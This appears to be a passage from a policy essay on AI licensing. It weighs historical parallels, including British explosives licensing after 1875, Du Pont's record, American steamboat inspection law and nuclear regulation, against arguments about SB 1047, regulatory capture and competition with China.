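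The War Secretary, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, did not defend what the committee had found, but said that Home Office officials considered many of Waltham Abbey's rules stricter than their own, and that he would accept Home Office inspection if it proved safer. Earlier that year he had told MPs that the factory was always in close touch with the chief inspector and adopted improvements as they appeared (Hansard). The Act therefore always had some influence on Waltham Abbey, although nobody could compel the factory to comply with it.

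The exempt factory's strict rules did little good when nobody checked that the men obeyed them. Yet in November 1893 a comparison of death rates would have shown it to be safer than most, and it had gone twenty-two quiet years despite matches lying about the grounds. AI developers have a much shorter record without a catastrophe, which is even weaker evidence that their precautions work.

### The American trade without federal licences

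The United States had no federal licensing of explosives until 1970, except under wartime laws. States and cities made their own rules or had none, and no federal inspectorate counted deaths in explosives factories in the nineteenth century. There is therefore no American death rate to compare with the British one for the relevant years.

Individual companies did keep records. At the Du Pont company's powder yards on the Brandywine in Delaware, 288 explosions killed 228 people between 1802 and 1921, nearly two deaths a year. One explosion, in October 1890, involved 80 tons of gunpowder, more than any earlier accidental gunpowder explosion that the British inspectors knew of. By Taylor's count, 71 people died in accidents at Waltham Abbey in 275 years, or about one every four years. Neither works held a licence under the 1875 Act, so the Act does not explain the difference in death rates.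 Du Pont's rate may have been higher because its yards made far more powder.

Private regulation in America was strongest on the railways. In 1907 the railway companies set up a Bureau of Explosives, whose inspectors checked how manufacturers packed explosives and how railway staff loaded them. A railway could refuse badly packed freight. Deaths from explosives in transit fell sharply within a few years. But this regulation was purely private only until 1908, when Congress gave a federal commission power to make binding rules for carrying explosives. The commission drew heavily on the bureau's work.

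The railways had a strong reason to be strict, because an explosion would destroy their own trains and stations. Manufacturers also had a direct interest in keeping their buildings far enough apart that an explosion in one wouldn't set off another, and their American Table of Distances covered the public as well. Self-regulation did least about dangers that did the industry itself little harm, such as sales to bombers.

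British factory boilers were a similar case. Parliament regulated boilers on passenger ships and trains in the middle of the nineteenth century, but *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* treats stationary boilers as a separate problem. Their owners relied for decades on insurers and associations of steam users, which had engineers inspect a boiler before covering it. Insurers could price the risk because boilers burst often enough for them to estimate a failure rate and the damage was usually local.

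An AI insurer would have neither advantage. Cloud companies are in the best position to act as the railways did, since they could refuse to serve a careless developer. But they would lose a valuable customer, and a cyberattack on a hospital would not damage their data centres.

The British Act very probably made factories more careful, as inspectors, MPs and a critical committee all reported, and the extra care presumably saved some lives. Without good figures from before 1876, or from a similar country that had no Act, nobody can say how many lives it saved or how much of the improvement was due to licensing.

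### Competition, new products and Nobel

Licensing did not stop the British industry from growing. Munroe cited the rise in factories and workers as evidence, though he regretted that the inspectors published no figures for output, which he thought the best test of the Act. Dynamite imports also fell, to about 372,000 pounds in weight in 1890 from an average of a million over the previous eight years, so foreign manufacturers were not obviously taking the business.

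The number of factories is a net figure, so it could hide the closure of many small makers. Some certainly disappeared. In 1898 Curtis's & Harvey, a large gunpowder company, merged with several of its rivals, but by then they were all losing customers to high explosives. The old mills had the easiest treatment under the Act, since their continuing certificates spared them the local hearing required of new competitors.

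Nobel's British company dominated the dynamite market. The licensing law raised the cost of entry, but Nobel's patent and a later merger did more to restrict competition. The company opened its factory at Ardeer in Scotland in the early 1870s, and the patent protected it from competitors until 1881. Licensed rivals then entered the market, and in 1886 Nobel's company joined several German producers in a holding company to end a price war.

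The American trade became even more concentrated without federal licences. By 1907, Du Pont had bought or taken control of most of its competitors. A federal court found that the company had broken antitrust law, and in 1912 ordered it to divide part of its business between two new companies, Hercules and Atlas.

New explosives kept arriving in Britain. By 1890 the inspectors' chemist was examining more samples of gelatine explosives than of dynamite, and that year's report included instructions for inventors who wanted a new explosive tested. Approval still caused delays, which could be dangerous. The inspectors had hoped to issue the new list of explosives permitted in coal mines by 31 March 1913, but the old list did not expire until 15 March 1914. For almost a year longer than planned, mines could use explosives that had not passed the harsher Rotherham test.

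The worst conflict of interest involved Frederick Abel again. In 1888 he joined a government committee that was choosing a smokeless powder for the army, and Nobel gave it details of his own invention, ballistite. Abel and a colleague, James Dewar, then patented a similar mixture, cordite, which the government adopted. Nobel's company sued and lost in the House of Lords in 1895. Whatever the merits of the patent case, an official adviser should not compete with an inventor who has shown him a secret. AI developers who open their training methods to government evaluators could reasonably ask for a rule that bars those evaluators from competing with them.

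France is the usual example of how state control can weaken national defence. The French state had a monopoly on gunpowder and refused to let Nobel's partner, Paul Barbe, make dynamite, so France had no dynamite factory when war with Prussia began in July 1870. That autumn its new government authorised Barbe to build one at Paulilles, near the Spanish border. Officials restored the monopoly after the war, but in 1875 a new law allowed private companies to make dynamite with official permission.

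The claim that state control left France short of dynamite is broadly right, but it is much harder to argue that dynamite would have changed the war. Prussia beat the French in mobilisation and artillery, and captured their emperor and one of his main armies at Sedan within seven weeks of the war's start. The shortage also came from a state monopoly, which allows no private producers, rather than from licensing. Britain and France both licensed private dynamite factories after 1875 and had plenty of dynamite.

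### The argument over licensing AI

Opponents of AI licensing fear regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Large developers have the money and experts to shape the rules, and they can afford to comply with rules that a new competitor can't. Officials depend on them for information and perhaps for their next jobs. A licence could then protect these companies from competition and gain the public's trust while doing little for the public.

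The explosives inspectors were close to the trade. Hodgetts (1909) wrote *The Rise and Progress of the British Explosives Industry* for a committee that included the chief inspector. Even so, the inspectors went on rejecting almost every chlorate explosive that manufacturers brought them, so closeness did not always make them lenient. Mines inspectors of the same period often blamed employers for explosions that killed ten or more people, but usually blamed the miner when blasting killed one man. An AI regulator might likewise be tough after a highly publicized disaster but accept the company's account of smaller incidents.

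Part of the small-firm argument is that a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If complying with a licence costs $5 million a year, that is 1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only 0.025 per cent for one earning $20 billion. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) reports that more than 140 start-ups signed a letter objecting to SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Critics also feared that developers would stop publishing open models to avoid liability for what others did with them.

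However, SB 1047 covered only models that had passed its compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, and a company that can spend that much on one training run is not small in the usual sense. The cost limit would also have let increasingly powerful models escape the law as training prices fell. One projection had the price of a training run at the bill's compute threshold falling from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. Starting in 2027, the state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but not the cost limit. Legislators can protect small companies with an exemption, but they have to revise it as training prices fall.

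The argument about China is that if American developers have to wait for permission and Chinese ones do not, the United States could lose its lead, and with it much of its influence over how everyone else uses AI. It might also have to defend against cyberattacks by models better than its own. Chinese developers were only months behind in late 2026, which makes this the most serious objection to a slow regulator.

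How much a wait matters depends on where it falls. A 30-day review before release delays the public by 30 days, but the developer can train its next model in the meantime, so its research need not slow down. A ban on using a new model to build the next one is different, because the delays add up. If each generation takes six months and has to wait two months before helping with the next, four generations take 32 months instead of 24. The eight lost months could be longer than the whole lead. (The real loss would be smaller if researchers could make progress without the newest model, and Chinese developers who learn from American models would be slower too.)

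Supporters of licensing can argue, as Boxer did about powder makers in 1865, that a law can make a careful company's competitors pay for the same precautions. This argument does not depend on the uncertain death figures. An AI company that spends two months on safety tests risks losing customers to one that spends two weeks, even if both would rather be careful. For the largest harms, the threat of damages cannot remove this pressure to test less.

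Boxer's argument is convincing within one country but weaker between countries. A law binds only the companies within its jurisdiction, and a British mill owner never had to worry that France would get ahead by ignoring rules on the distance between magazines. Supporters of licensing AI therefore need either an agreement with China or a licensing process quick enough to preserve most of the lead over China.

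### Steamboats

American steamboat law tests whether the explosives record was unusual. It also dealt with explosions, but Congress needed three attempts to make it work.

The first Act followed the loss of the *Moselle* at Cincinnati in April 1838, when all four boilers exploded at once and about 150 people died or went missing. It required steamboat owners to get a certificate from an inspector appointed by the local federal judge. Inspectors had to check that boilers were safe and lifeboats "suitable", but the Act did not define either word. Judges knew little about boilers, and people who did know about them were usually disqualified as inspectors because they had money in the business, so some judges appointed men with doubtful qualifications. Standards varied from place to place.

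In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire near New York while racing another boat. It was carrying about 500 passengers and had two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a much more detailed law 33 days later. Inspectors had to test each boiler by filling it with water under pressure, which reveals weak plates without the danger of steam. Owners could use only listed boiler materials and had to carry a set number of lifeboats. Pilots and engineers needed licences for the first time.

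The 1852 Act seems to have worked quite well. In 1966 the historian John Burke cited a list of steamboat explosions that killed 1,155 people from 1848 to 1852 and 224 from 1854 to 1858, a fall of about 80 per cent. This is a clearer result than any available for the 1875 Act, although a few large explosions can change a five-year total a great deal.

Enforcement stayed local, however. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi with a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people on board, far above its capacity. More than 1,700 died. In 1871 Congress created a national Steamboat Inspection Service, which set uniform qualifications for inspectors, investigated accidents and could limit passenger numbers.

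*Boiler Wrecks* argues that steamboats never again needed reform on that scale. This is too generous to the service. In 1904 the *General Slocum* burned in New York's East River and about a thousand people died, many of them wearing rotten life jackets that an inspector had passed a few weeks earlier.

The same article criticises SB 1047 for leaving technical details to a future agency, as the 1838 Act had left them to inspectors. The British experience makes this look less like a mistake, and suggests that who fills in the details matters more than whether they are in the original law. Parliament also left many details until later, especially for new explosives, but it left them to the Home Secretary, who had expert inspectors to advise him. In 1838 Congress left them to whatever inspectors each judge could find.

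Steamboats are a limited guide to AI, because a water test can show whether a boiler holds its working pressure, and nobody has an equally direct test of whether a model is safe. Steamboat racing is a closer parallel. The 1852 Act banned tampering with safety valves but not racing, so crews could keep competing for speed within the pressure limit. AI companies could likewise pass every required test and still rush each other into releasing models that nobody understands well.

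### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a stricter model than explosives, and supporters and opponents of AI licensing both cite it. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States until critics persuaded Congress that the two jobs conflicted. A separate regulator took over the safety work in 1975. The worst accident at an American commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, melted part of the core but caused no confirmed deaths.

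The Soviet Union had no independent regulator with comparable powers, so the state checked its own work, as the British state did at Waltham Abbey. The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 killed about 30 people within a few months and exposed many more to radiation.

Nuclear safety in the United States came with a steep drop in reactor construction. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered no more for about thirty years. Opponents of regulation blame rules that changed during construction, which forced builders to redo finished parts and pay interest on the delay. The rules did add to costs, but demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and interest rates rose. France also licensed its reactors, but its single state-owned utility brought more than fifty into service in less than twenty years, building the same few designs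 again and again.

The people harmed by too little nuclear power are hard to count. Kharecha and Hansen, two climate scientists, estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide since 1971, mainly by replacing coal and its pollution. If that is even roughly right, building more reactors could have saved many more people. A strict AI regulator could do similar unseen harm by delaying a model that helps doctors or finds flaws in software before criminals do. The regulator could not list the victims in its annual report, just as the explosives inspectors could not list the miners who might have lived if a safer explosive had reached them a year earlier.

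Nuclear regulation would be difficult to copy for AI. It relies on scarce, hard-to-make materials that international inspectors can weigh and seal. It is also very slow. NuScale, an American company, applied for approval of a small reactor design at the end of 2016 and received its final certificate in January 2023. A six-year review is barely tolerable for a reactor design that may stay in use for decades, but a frontier model would be obsolete long before such a review ended.
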